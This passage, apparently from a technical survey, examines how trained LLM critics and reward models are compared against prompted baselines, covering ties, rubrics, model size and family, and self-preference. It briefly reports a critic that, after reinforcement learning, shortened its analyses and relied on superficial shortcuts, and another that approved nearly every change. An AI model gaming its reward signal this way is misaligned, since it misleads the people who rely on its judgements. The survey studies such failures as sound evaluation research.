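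Longer instructions can also make a critic less accurate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a rubric for each JudgeBench question, from the question alone, and then judge by it. Its score fell from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%, and the same procedure lowered Llama-3.1-405B's score from 57.4% to 41.5%. Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria that add noise. Ties may also contribute. The critic marks each criterion as met or not, adds up the weighted results, and prefers a response only if its total is strictly higher. Broad criteria that both responses meet therefore produce equal totals. If a tie earns no credit, a critic can score below 50% without preferring wrong answers.

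Their own method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), is designed to remove such criteria. Whenever more than two of eight sample responses to the question meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. RRD then discards near-duplicates and criteria that favour a weak model's output over a strong one's, and repeats the process until few new criteria pass these filters. It also adjusts the weights so that several criteria measuring much the same thing do not dominate the total. With RRD, GPT-4o reaches 73.3% on JudgeBench and Llama-3.1-405B reaches 64.8%.

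The 17.7-point gain, achieved without changing GPT-4o's weights, may overstate how weak a plain prompt is as a baseline, because four of the eight sample responses come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a different and generally stronger model. JudgeBench questions have checkable answers, so a criterion written with those responses in view could contain the solution. Letting GPT-4o see the samples while it wrote an ordinary rubric raised its score from 42.9% to 66.8%, and the whole refinement procedure added another 6.5 points. A trained critic that never saw Gemini's answers did not have the same information, so the fair control would use sample responses from GPT-4o alone.

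These results cover one or two models each. Liu and colleagues tested 15 judging procedures on 25 open models, using four sets of human-labelled pairs and averaging accuracy over both orders of the responses. The simplest procedure, which asks for a verdict directly, averaged 66.2%. The best one, which has the model analyse each response separately before comparing them, averaged 67.9%. Most of the elaborate procedures, including staged debates between roles played by the same model, did worse than the simplest one. The worst, which asks for a review of several aspects in a single pass, averaged 60.8%.

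A well-known prompt therefore does not guarantee a strong baseline. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4o with the judging prompts from three popular tests of chat models. It scored 81.1% with AlpacaEval's prompt and at most 83.0% with the other two, compared with 85.7% with the plain prompt. The three tests' prompts were designed to rank whole systems over many questions, which may be why they do less well on single pairs.

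The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of procedure. Averaged over the 15 procedures, the 25 models' scores ranged from 50.3% to 84.2%. The models' ranking hardly depended on the prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.983 between scores with the plain procedure and average scores. A developer choosing which general-purpose model to use as a baseline can therefore rely on one reasonable prompt. The developer still has to tune the procedure to find the chosen model's best score, and the best procedure varies from model to model. Using each model's best procedure on each dataset raised every model's average score above its score with the plain procedure, by between 2.5 and 9.4 points. These gains are somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues picked the best procedure on the same items they used to measure the gains.

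Weaker models tended to gain more, so a small untrained counterpart needs more prompt work than a frontier model does. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, also found weaker models more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. They tested how well models judge whether an agent's long report or coding record meets a given criterion. On research reports, the small model Qwen3.5-9B scores 88.1% and the best of 18 models scores 94.7%, about the level of individual human annotators. On coding records, Qwen3.5-9B scores 71.6% and the best model 89.4%. So a small prompted critic can be a respectable baseline for some kinds of material but a poor one for others.

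Good prompting doesn't always close the gap to a trained critic. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, OffsetBias, a critic fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B, scores 80.7%, while its base model scores 62.1% with the plain procedure. Using the test labels to choose the best procedure for the base model on each dataset would add 8.7 points. OffsetBias would still lead by about ten points, so a weak prompt can't explain most of the gap.

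### How the score is read, and what happens to ties

Scalar reward models almost never give two responses the same score, but prompted critics with a coarse rating scale often do. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, avoid this without any training. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual method keeps only the most probable score, while theirs takes the average over all of them, weighted by probability:

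$$s_{ck}=\sum_{g=1}^{G}\phi_g\,P_{ck}(g),\qquad R=\operatorname{mean}_{c,k}(s_{ck})$$

The first formula scores an agent's attempt at a task from a single judgement, the *k*th one on criterion *c*. It multiplies the value *φ* of each of the *G* possible scores by the probability *P* that the critic gives that score, then adds the results. The final score *R* is the average over *K* repeated judgements on each of *C* criteria. Suppose a critic gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another attempt 90% and 10%. The usual method scores both as 4. The weighted averages are 4.4 and 4.1, so the first attempt ranks higher.

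Kwok and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They measured how often the critic scored a successful attempt above a failed one. With ordinary discrete scores, 26.7% of comparisons were ties. Raising *G* from 1 to 20 increased accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. A scale with only one possible score could not separate attempts, so *G* = 1 presumably means reading only the most probable token. Raising the number of repeated judgements from one to 16 increased accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Both series seem to end at the same setting, so adding the two gains would be a mistake.

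The remaining gain came from splitting the question into three separate criteria: whether the attempt met the specification, whether its output had the right form, and whether its logs were free of errors. The critic scored between 75.2% and 76.4% on each criterion alone and 78.3% on the three combined. Using three criteria also triples the number of judgements, so running one criterion three times as often would show how much of the gain comes from averaging alone.

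How ties are scored greatly affects these comparisons. Kwok and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the successful attempt gets the higher score, so every tie is an error. Anyone using the critic to choose between two attempts would break a tie at random and be right half the time. Their results for GPT-5.5, whose token probabilities are not available, show the effect of giving ties half credit. In the discrete version, GPT-5.5 rates each attempt from 1 to 10. In the continuous version, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads GPT-5.5's reasoning and supplies the probabilities. The half-credit column below is calculated from the published figures.

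| Judgements averaged | Discrete, ties as errors | Ties | Discrete, half credit for ties | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The five-point lead that the continuous version has with a single judgement disappears. Breaking GPT-5.5's ties at random would have worked about as well as using the second model, unless the second model broke ties better than chance but lost that gain on other pairs.

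The results for Gemini alone support the same conclusion. Kwok and colleagues report that one continuous judgement matches the average of 16 discrete ones, which puts the accuracy of the discrete average near 74.7%. Half credit for the 5.5% of pairs still tied would raise it to about 77.4%, against 77.5% for 16 continuous judgements. They also report that the signal-to-noise ratio (the successful attempt's average lead divided by the standard deviation of that lead) rises only from 0.775 to 0.799 as *G* goes from 1 to 20. If the leads followed a bell curve, that change would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point.

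A finer reading of the critic's scores does help on some pairs. On one database task, the discrete critic tied in 88 of 100 repetitions and was right in the other 12, which gives a score of 56 if ties get half credit. Averaging over the same five-point scale gave 69 right, and a 20-point scale gave 77. The failed attempt had a real flaw, but the critic treated it as minor, and whole-number scores could not express a slight preference.

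A fair baseline should set a rule for ties before the test and apply it to every critic. Where token probabilities are available, reading them takes little compute and removes the problem of ties.

The effect on a comparison with trained critics can be large. Kwok and colleagues also tested robotics reward models on 500 pairs of videos. For each pair, the critic had to say which robot made more progress on a task.

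| Critic | Training for robotics | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B, discrete score | none | 70.8% |
| Robometer-4B | about 1 million comparisons | 78.8% |
| RoboReward-8B | about 45,000 episodes | 81.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, continuous, one judgement | none | 81.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, continuous, eight judgements | none | 87.4% |

A developer who used the discrete baseline would report that RoboReward-8B beats a prompted model more than four times its size by over ten points. If the developer read the same prompted model's scores continuously, the two would be level, and with eight judgements the prompted model would lead by six points. Ties probably explain part of the prompted model's jump from 70.8%, as they do on Terminal-Bench.

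The six-point lead is also hard to interpret because the prompted model is much larger and its winning score averages eight judgements. When Kwok and colleagues applied continuous scoring with eight judgements to RoboReward-8B, its average error against human ratings fell from 1.11 to 0.72. A fair table would also give RoboReward-8B's accuracy on the 500 pairs under that treatment. Any critic that writes its scores as tokens can use continuous scoring and repeated judgements, so a tester should offer both methods to both sides and count the extra computation.

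### Rubrics and fine-tuning with the same labels

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to giving a prompted critic the same information as a trained one. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources and asked 21 models to give an overall verdict on each pair and to compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. They set aside a quarter of the clearly labelled pairs for testing and used the rest to adapt the critics.

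Among 19 of the models, pairs that chose different winners still agreed on an average of 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, so much of their disagreement seems to come from how they weigh the attributes. The sources differ in the same way. The preferred response tends to be the wordier one in Nectar, which was labelled by AI, but the less wordy one in one of the benchmark sources. A bare prompt doesn't specify which standard a test applies, so a general-purpose model may score badly even if it compares the attributes much as the other critics do. Agreement is lower on some of the most important attributes, at 66.0% for whether the final answer is correct and 64.2% for factual accuracy, so better instructions about priorities cannot remove all of the disagreement.

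Cao and colleagues adapted four of the models in several ways. They fine-tuned each one with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They also wrote a rubric prompt for each model and source, naming the six attributes that best predicted the training labels. The third method, reweighting, leaves the model unchanged and fits a formula to its attribute verdicts **d**:

$$\Pr(\text{A is better}\mid \mathbf d)=\sigma(b+\mathbf w^{\mathsf T}\mathbf d)$$

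Each attribute gets a weight in **w**, *b* is a constant, and *σ* turns the total into a probability. All three methods in the table use the full training set.

| Model | No adaptation | Rubric prompt | Reweighting, 87 attributes | Fine-tuning | Lead of fine-tuning over no adaptation / rubric prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 69.49% | 72.94% | 9.2 / 6.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 71.58% | 73.50% | 6.8 / 5.4 |
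| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 74.29% | 75.65% | 4.9 / 2.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 72.04% | 68.48% | 1.6 / 0.4 |

The apparent benefit of fine-tuning shrinks by between a fifth and three quarters when a rubric states what the labels reward. A clear benefit remains on the three Qwen models, but almost none remains on Llama-4-Scout, where reweighting beats fine-tuning by more than three points.

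With few labels, fine-tuning does worse than reweighting. Given 256 labels from each source, fine-tuning improved one of the four models by 1.9 points, barely changed two and made Llama-4-Scout worse by 2.1. Reweighting with the same labels improved all four, by between 1.7 and 4.1 points. Cao and colleagues conclude that reweighting outperforms fine-tuning. That is true at this budget, but with the full training set it is true only for Llama-4-Scout.

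Reweighting is a demanding baseline for a trained critic because it uses the same labels and doesn't change the language model. Judging 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls per pair, though a version with six attributes needs only 12 and loses less than 1.5 points on every model. Reweighting can also exploit superficial patterns. On pairs from RM-Bench, whose responses differ clearly in style, it brought several models close to perfect agreement with the labels. Excluding RM-Bench lowers the average gain across all 21 models from 5.5 points to 4.0.

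### Whether the baseline is a moving target

A developer may object that this standard is impossible to meet. Someone could always write a better prompt that erases the trained critic's lead, so the developer would have to keep improving a competitor's method indefinitely.

The objection has some force, because no amount of tuning can prove that a better prompt doesn't exist. Before Shen and colleagues' result, few people would have expected GPT-4o to gain 17.7 points on JudgeBench from changes to its rubric, even with help from another model's answers. But the trained critic might also do better with more data or a different learning rate. Developers accept that uncertainty in training because they report what they trained and for how long, and they can report prompt tuning the same way. The claim then becomes that the trained critic beats the best prompt found within a stated budget, which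 they can test.

The budget should cover the number of prompts tried, the labelled examples used to choose between them and the calls made to the model. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred labelled examples is reasonable, since reweighting gained little beyond 128 to 256 on the three sources where they varied the number. Prompt tuning is a different procedure and may level off at a different number, but a developer with a training set of tens of thousands can easily spare a few hundred.

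Those labels need to form a development set, separate from the test set. With 256 pairs and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2.9 points. If a developer tries 15 equally good prompts and their scores vary independently, the top-scoring prompt will look about five points better than it is. The inflation is smaller in practice because every prompt is scored on the same pairs, but it could still hide a typical difference between critics or create a false one. The developer should also use the development set to choose the trained critic's settings, and then run each finished critic on the test set once.

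It also helps to publish the best development score after each new prompt, which shows how much the tuning budget limited the baseline. If the score stopped rising after the fifth of 15 prompts and the trained critic leads by eight points, further tuning along the same lines is unlikely to reverse the result. If the score was still rising at the end and the lead is two points, the comparison is unfinished. These scores can't rule out that a new kind of prompt, such as one with sample answers, would do better.

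Finally, the report should name the exact version of the prompted model and the date of the run. Liu and colleagues tested the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o with the same plain prompt. The May version averaged 84.0% and the August version 85.7%. This 1.7-point difference equals the average gain from the best of their 15 judging procedures, and readers would not see it in a paper that named the model only as "GPT-4o".

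## Same base model, trained and untrained: controlling for size and family

A developer who has tuned the prompt must still choose which model to prompt. If they choose only one large commercial model, the comparison mixes the effect of training with differences in size, family and release date. Separating these effects requires several baselines that share the same test items, prompt information and scoring rule.

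| Models compared | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|
| Trained critic and its untrained counterpart | Everything training added, including practice with the format |
| Small and large models of one family, both untrained | Size, before training |
| Small and large models of one family, both trained on the same data | Size, after training |
| Two families at equal size, with the same training | Family, meaning architecture, pre-training data and the developer's earlier fine-tuning |
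| Trained critic and a current frontier model with a tuned prompt | Whether a user needs the trained critic at all |

Only the top row measures the effect of training. The bottom row matters most to a buyer, but its result can change with every new frontier release, whereas the gain over an untrained counterpart stays the same.

The untrained counterpart has to be the exact checkpoint that training started from. Developers often release both a "base" version of a model and an "instruct" version that follows prompts. If a critic was trained from the base version, its counterpart may fail simply because it can't follow the judging prompt, so the tester should run the instruct version as well.

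A scalar reward model has no direct untrained counterpart, because its new output layer has random weights until training begins. The tester can instead prompt the original language model for ratings, or train only the new layer and keep the rest of the network frozen. The second option shows how much of the reward model's judgement was already available in the base model.

### The idea-critic study

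*Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports enough of these comparisons to work through the arithmetic. Each critic reads a task description and summaries of a machine-learning program and a proposed change to it, then predicts whether the change will improve the result, leave it unchanged or make it worse. The label comes from running the changed program.

The critic first learns from about 11,000 critiques written by Gemini-3.1-Pro, a Google model. Bai and colleagues kept only critiques whose verdict matched the execution result. Where Gemini kept failing, they told it the answer and had it write reasoning to fit, so the critic learns from execution results as well as from Gemini. They then trained the critic with reinforcement learning on about 15,500 further examples, rewarding each correct verdict.

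The table gives accuracy at judging whether the change improves the program, over about 1,500 test items. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | none | 49.9% | 48% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | fine-tuned | 62.4% | 59% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 66.7% | 62% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | none | 49.9% | 51% |
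| Qwen-3.5-35B | fine-tuned | 65.4% | 61% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 68.5% | 66% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | none, prompted | 54.3% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | general-purpose critic training | 58.4% | 50% |

In plain accuracy, fine-tuning adds 12.5 points to the 9B model and 15.5 to the 35B model. The second stage adds another 4.3 and 3.1 points, respectively. The two models are equally accurate before training, but the 35B model leads by 3.0 points after fine-tuning and by 1.8 after the second stage.

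These effects don't add up to a unique breakdown. Going from the untrained 9B model to the fine-tuned 35B model gains 15.5 points. If training comes first, it gets credit for 12.5 points and size for 3.0. If size comes first, training gets all 15.5 and size gets nothing. Writing *A* for accuracy, the gap between the two accounts is the interaction between size and training:

$$(A_{35,\text{trained}}-A_{35,\text{untrained}})-(A_{9,\text{trained}}-A_{9,\text{untrained}}) = 15.5-12.5 = 3.0$$

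Readers can see this when a paper reports all four numbers, but not when it reports only those for the large trained model and the small untrained one.

### A baseline that always says "improve"

The DeepSeek row shows a problem with plain accuracy. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a public critic with no training on this task, scores 58.4%, ahead of Gemini and both untrained Qwen models. But 58.4% is also the share of improvements in the data from which Bai and colleagues drew the test items, so a program that always answered "improve" would score about 58%. DeepSeek-GRM's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 73.6%, and the same program would get 73.7%, so the critic seems to have approved nearly everything.

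Balanced accuracy removes that advantage. It averages the share of real improvements that the critic approves and the share of other changes that it rejects. A critic that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The published accuracy and F1 are enough to calculate both shares if 58.4% of the test items are improvements, as DeepSeek-GRM's scores suggest.

On this measure, the two untrained Qwen models are at chance and Gemini is slightly above it. Fine-tuning adds about 11 points at both sizes, so the models learn more than how often changes succeed. The interaction between size and fine-tuning largely disappears. The larger model leads by two to three points at every stage. It appeared to have no advantage before training because of how often each model answered "improve". Each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the lead is uncertain.

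### What the second stage changed

The step from 62.4% to 66.7% combines more data with a different training method and a different mix of labels. Bai and colleagues balanced the second set so that improvements, ties and losses were equally common. Another run that fine-tunes on all 26,500 examples without reinforcement learning would isolate the effect of the data, and reinforcement learning on the original 11,000 would isolate the effect of the method.

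One ablation shows that extra examples alone were not enough. The main critics must compare the two programs on every item of a task-specific rubric before giving a verdict. Bai and colleagues also trained a 9B critic with no required reasoning format. After fine-tuning, it scored 61.0%, close to the main critic's 62.4%. After reinforcement learning, it fell to 49.1%, and its analyses became shorter and relied on superficial shortcuts.

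### Why Gemini's score is too low

The trained 9B critic beats Gemini by 12.4 points, but the selection of test items puts Gemini at a disadvantage. Bai and colleagues sorted items by how much help Gemini needed to write a correct critique, using a finer five-way label that also records the size of an improvement. They took about 500 items from each of three groups. In two of these groups, Gemini had missed the label in all eight of its unaided attempts. Those two groups make up two thirds of the test but only 55.5% of the original pool.

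Correcting their results by weighting each group by its share of the pool raises Gemini to about 58% and the trained 9B critic to 67.5%, so the critic's lead shrinks to just under ten points. Gemini scores 74.8% on the items it had labelled correctly at least once, compared with 72.4% for the trained 9B critic and 74.0% for the trained 35B critic, but selecting items this way favours Gemini.

Gemini-3.1-Pro also only partly represents frontier models. It came out in February 2026, eight months before the study. Bai and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to write the rubrics but give no score for it as a critic.

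### The same critics inside a search

Bai and colleagues also ran the untrained models in the system they built the critics for. In each round, Gemini proposes 16 changes, the critic picks one, and the system tests it, using one of the 30 test runs allowed per task. Without a critic, the system averages 38.77 on a normalised scale across 11 domains. The untrained 9B model raises this to 39.22 and the trained one to 41.51, so training accounts for about five sixths of the gain.

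The split is different on the 20 tasks that Bai and colleagues kept out of the critics' training. The average rises from 30.44 without a critic to 32.51 with the untrained 9B model and 34.24 with the trained one, so the untrained model accounts for more than half of the gain. Much of its share probably comes from three language-model tasks. Bai and colleagues highlight this domain's rise from 18.04 to 32.57 with the trained 9B critic, but the untrained model reaches 32.48.

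It is odd that a model at chance on the labelled test helps the search this much. Combining the critic's 16 votes per idea may give a useful signal that a single verdict doesn't, or a few lucky runs may have determined the result in a small domain. The published averages have no error bars, so distinguishing these explanations would require repeated searches. Either way, only the comparison with the untrained model shows that training contributed almost nothing in the domain with the largest gain.

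### Several base models with the same training

In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of critic from four base models. At each step of a programming task, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B proposes four actions and takes the one the critic scores highest. The critic's training targets come from value functions in reinforcement learning, but here it is used to judge proposed actions. The test has 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, with ten runs per setting.

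Without a critic, the agent solves 16.2% of the tasks. A critic built on Qwen2.5-7B raises this to 20.2%, and one built on Llama-3.1-8B raises it to 21.0%. With the larger Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B critics, the agent solves 22.8% and 26.8%. Using the larger model adds 2.6 points in the Qwen family and 5.8 in the Llama family. Using Llama instead of Qwen adds 0.8 points with the small models and 4.0 with the large ones.

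The standard error on each figure is about 1.1 points, so the 4.0-point difference is probably not due to random variation between runs, but it may still have little to do with model family. Zainullina and colleagues searched extensively for good training settings for Llama-3.1-70B, then reused them for the other three models. They warn that this may explain part of Llama's lead over Qwen. The same caveat applies to size, since the small models also trained with settings chosen for a 70B model. Trying the same few learning rates on every base model would make both comparisons fairer.

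The comparison includes no untrained critic, so it is unclear how much of the best critic's 10.6-point gain comes from training and how much from the base model. Prompting an untrained Llama-3.1-70B to choose among the same four actions would separate the two.

The reward models that Malik and colleagues trained alongside RewardBench 2 show how much a reward model's performance depends on its starting checkpoint. The table gives the best reward model from each starting checkpoint, all trained on the same combination of two preference datasets. Tülu is Ai2's series of fine-tuned models, and the Tülu versions here were built from the same raw Llama model as Meta's Instruct version. SFT, DPO and RL are successive stages of Tülu's fine-tuning.

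| Starting checkpoint | Average | Maths | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | 64.9 | 61.2 | 54.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 68.2 | 57.9 | 60.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after RL | 68.7 | 61.7 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, raw | 68.2 | 68.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 87.6 |

The models in the first five rows have the same size, architecture and pre-training, yet their scores differ by up to 7.9 points. Going from 8B to 70B adds only 3.3 points for Llama Instruct and 4.0 for Tülu SFT. Two critics "based on Llama 3.1 8B" can therefore differ more than two critics of very different sizes. Uneven tuning probably doesn't explain Llama Instruct's lead, because Malik and colleagues did most of their early tuning on the SFT version of Tülu.

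The effect of model family depends on the training data. With either dataset alone, the reward models built on Llama Instruct lead those built on Qwen Instruct by about six points (69.4 to 63.7 with one, 70.5 to 64.5 with the other). With both datasets combined, Qwen leads by half a point. In maths, the 7B Qwen reward model beats even the 70B Llama one, by 71.6 to 69.9. A comparison using only one dataset therefore can't show that Llama makes better reward models in general.

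### CriticGen's size ladder

Du and colleagues chose their baselines for CriticGen to cover most of these comparisons. The table shows how well each model's scores correlate with the reference scores from GPT-5.

| Model | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.636 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.814 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.810 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.757 | 0.941 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.834 | 0.956 |
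| Mistral-7B | 0.629 | – |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.805 | – |

Doubling the size of Qwen2.5 from 7B to 14B raises the correlation by 0.18, but doubling it again adds nothing. Training the 7B model raises it by 0.32. No untrained model in the table scores close to the trained 7B critic, so size alone can't explain its score. Mistral is within 0.01 of Qwen at both 7B and 14B, so family hardly matters at equal size. Training also reduces the gap between the highest and lowest of the three base models from 0.20 to 0.015.

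This is strong evidence that training caused the gain, but the measure rewards agreement with GPT-5, which also wrote the training data. The problem is clearer in the written reasons, which Du and colleagues score by their overlap in meaning with GPT-5's reason for the same item. The untrained Qwen2.5 models score 0.580, 0.582 and 0.584 as they grow from 7B to 32B, and training lifts the 7B model to 0.715. If the measure captured insight into the answer, the 32B model should score clearly higher than the 7B one. The flat results suggest that it mostly captures how closely a model's reasons resemble GPT-5's way of explaining.

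Training matters less when the models rewrite the answers. The CriticGen version built on Qwen2.5-7B improves 73.2% of answers, compared with 69.5% for the same model without the training. The untrained Ministral-3-14B, which is twice the size, improves 73.8%, so on this measure a larger model can replace the specialised training.

### CriticGPT and its ChatGPT baseline

Before these studies, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI had already started a critic and its baseline from the same checkpoint in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a member of the GPT-4 family that writes comments on code. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and rated critiques of the result. Those ratings trained a reward model, which then trained the critic. The baseline was ChatGPT, prompted to find problems. The reward models for both also started from the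 shared checkpoint.

The best-known results compare the critic with people. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per item. These figures show the critiques were useful, but they don't isolate the effect of training, because prompted ChatGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did.

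To measure the effect of training, McAleese and colleagues compared ChatGPT and CriticGPT at several sizes. They estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT. They call this extrapolation naive, and it applies only to inserted bugs, which closely resemble CriticGPT's training data.

ChatGPT had its own extensive fine-tuning, with more data and compute than CriticGPT's, so it was not strictly an untrained counterpart. McAleese and colleagues therefore trained a second ChatGPT on a subset of the usual data, for about as long as CriticGPT and with similar settings. On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this second ChatGPT. That result is better evidence for the value of critique data than the comparison with the full ChatGPT. On the same bugs, the full ChatGPT could be more comprehensive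 than CriticGPT unless CriticGPT also searched over 28 candidate critiques.

Later studies changed the evidence more than the design. Bai and colleagues replace contractors' ratings with execution results and report the starting checkpoint with no extra training. Zainullina and colleagues apply critics to whole programming tasks, rather than the short pieces of code used with CriticGPT. Newer critics also learn from text generated by another company's model, which is cheaper than paying contractors but creates new links between model families.

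### Judging one's own family

A critic shows self-preference when it rates an output higher because its own model family produced it. Researchers first documented this in prompted critics, and Malik and colleagues looked for it in reward models. They collected eight models' responses to 977 prompts and had reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen rank the responses to each prompt.

The eight models differ in quality, so a Llama-based reward model might rank Llama's responses highly just because they are good. Malik and colleagues therefore checked whether Llama-based reward models ranked Llama's responses higher than the other reward models ranked the same responses. They did, and the same held for Tülu and Qwen. The effect is small but statistically significant, and it remains when the comparison is limited to reward models trained on the same data.

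Shared errors are a different problem from self-preference. A model may write a false statement as a generator and accept the same statement as a critic, regardless of style. This may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on JudgeBench pairs written by GPT-4o but 44.8% on pairs it wrote itself, since its wrong answers presumably include mistakes it would make again while judging. Self-preference can't explain the drop in any simple way, because Claude wrote both responses in each of those pairs.

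The two sets also contain different questions. JudgeBench drops any question that the generator always gets right, so a stronger generator tends to leave harder questions, which would lower every critic's score.

Preference leakage occurs when the model that judges a system is related to the model that produced the system's training data. The judge then rewards habits that the system copied from the judge's own family. Du and colleagues used GPT-5 both to write CriticGen's training data and to decide whether the rewritten answers were better, so preference leakage could have affected those decisions. The reference scores are somewhat protected because models from two other developers had to agree with them.

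Reward models can pick up a similar bias. Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked Tülu's responses higher when trained on Tülu's preference data than when trained on another dataset. Tülu's data included responses from one Tülu model and had been used to train another. A reward model's training data can therefore make it favour a model family even if its base model comes from a different one. Testers should record the source of the responses, critiques and labels in a critic's training data, as well as the name of its base model.

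### Crossing generators with critics

The way to separate a family effect from hard questions and strong critics is to have critics from two families each judge outputs from both. Let *A* be accuracy, with the critic's family as the first subscript and the generator's as the second. The average advantage of judging one's own family is

$$F=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{11}+A_{22}-A_{12}-A_{21}\right)$$

A critic that is better on everything raises one positive term and one negative term equally, so its overall skill cancels out of *F*. The effect of an easier set of questions cancels for the same reason. A negative *F* means critics do worse on their own family's outputs.

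JudgeBench shows why all four numbers are necessary. GPT-4o scores 56.6% on its own pairs, while Claude scores 44.8% on its own pairs and 64.3% on GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o scores *x*% on Claude's pairs, the family effect is *F* = (37.1 − *x*)/2 points. If *x* is about 37, there is no family effect, and Claude's pairs are harder for both critics. If *x* is about 57, the critics score an average of ten points lower on their own pairs than on each other's.

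A test of self-preference needs different pairs, with one response from each family, and the critic's own family should be right in half of them. If the critic is correct on 80% of pairs when its own family is right and on 60% when the other family is right, it favors its own family. The tester should also run a critic from the other family on the same pairs, in case one generator's mistakes are easier to spot.

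The same grid can show whether the benefit of training depends on the generator. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote all the proposals and summaries in Bai and colleagues' labelled data, for both training and testing. Suppose the trained 9B critic beats its untrained counterpart by 12 points on Gemini's proposals but by only four on Claude's. Eight of the 12 points would then depend on familiarity with Gemini. With two generators and two base models, and each base model tested with and without training, the full grid has eight cells. The tester has to train only two critics to fill it, and the rest of the work is judging.

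Using labels from a neutral source matters as much as the grid. If a model from one family supplies the labels, critics from that family share some of its errors and get credit for them. Labels from execution results or checked answers avoid this problem. For open-ended writing, where neither exists, a tester can use human labels or repeat the analysis with labels from a second family and see whether the ranking changes.

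Family can have the opposite effect when a reward model is used to train a generator. Malik and colleagues got much worse results when the two models came from different lineages.

### What a parameter count leaves out

"Equal size" usually means an equal number of parameters, but parameter count can be a poor guide to ability or cost. One reason is that newer models can outperform larger, older ones. In CriticGen's results, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B beats Qwen2.5-7B by 0.757 to 0.636, and Qwen3.5-9B beats Qwen2.5-32B by 0.834 to 0.810. A critic trained from a new 9B model and compared with an old 32B model may therefore seem to have overcome a large disadvantage when it had none. The larger baseline should come from the same generation as the critic.

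Total parameter count can also overstate how much of a model is used for each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, to process a token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the base of a 16B critic in the idea-critic study, uses about 2.4 billion per token. Bai and colleagues give only a total for their 35B model. If it is also a mixture of experts with a few billion active parameters, it does less computation per token than an ordinary 9B model, and the small advantage of "size" in their results would be less surprising.

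Critics differ as well in how much they write before a verdict. A rough estimate of the computation for one judgement is

$$C\approx 2\,N_{\text{active}}\,(T_{\text{read}}+T_{\text{written}})$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *T* counts tokens. Suppose two critics each read 1,000 tokens. One has 9 billion active parameters and writes 1,000 tokens. The other has 3 billion and writes 5,000. Both need about 36 trillion operations, although one name might say 9B and the other 35B.

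If training has made a critic write more, the tester can equalize computation by letting the untrained model reason for longer or by averaging several of its verdicts. Reporting results both at each model's natural length and at equal computation shows how much of the training gain comes from longer reasoning.

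## Choosing from a fixed pool: pass@k with and without a critic

Most of the same-base comparisons above measure how often a critic's verdict matches a label. In practice, a critic often has to choose one of several generated answers to give the user. A fixed candidate pool tests this ability to choose directly.

A critic that only selects from a fixed pool can change best-of-k accuracy but not pass@k. Choosing at random gives an accuracy equal to pass@1, and a perfect critic reaches pass@k. A useful critic scores between the two, and one that tends to prefer wrong answers scores below pass@1. If a paper reports that a selecting critic raised pass@8, it has probably mislabelled best-of-8 accuracy.

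### Estimating both quantities from one pool

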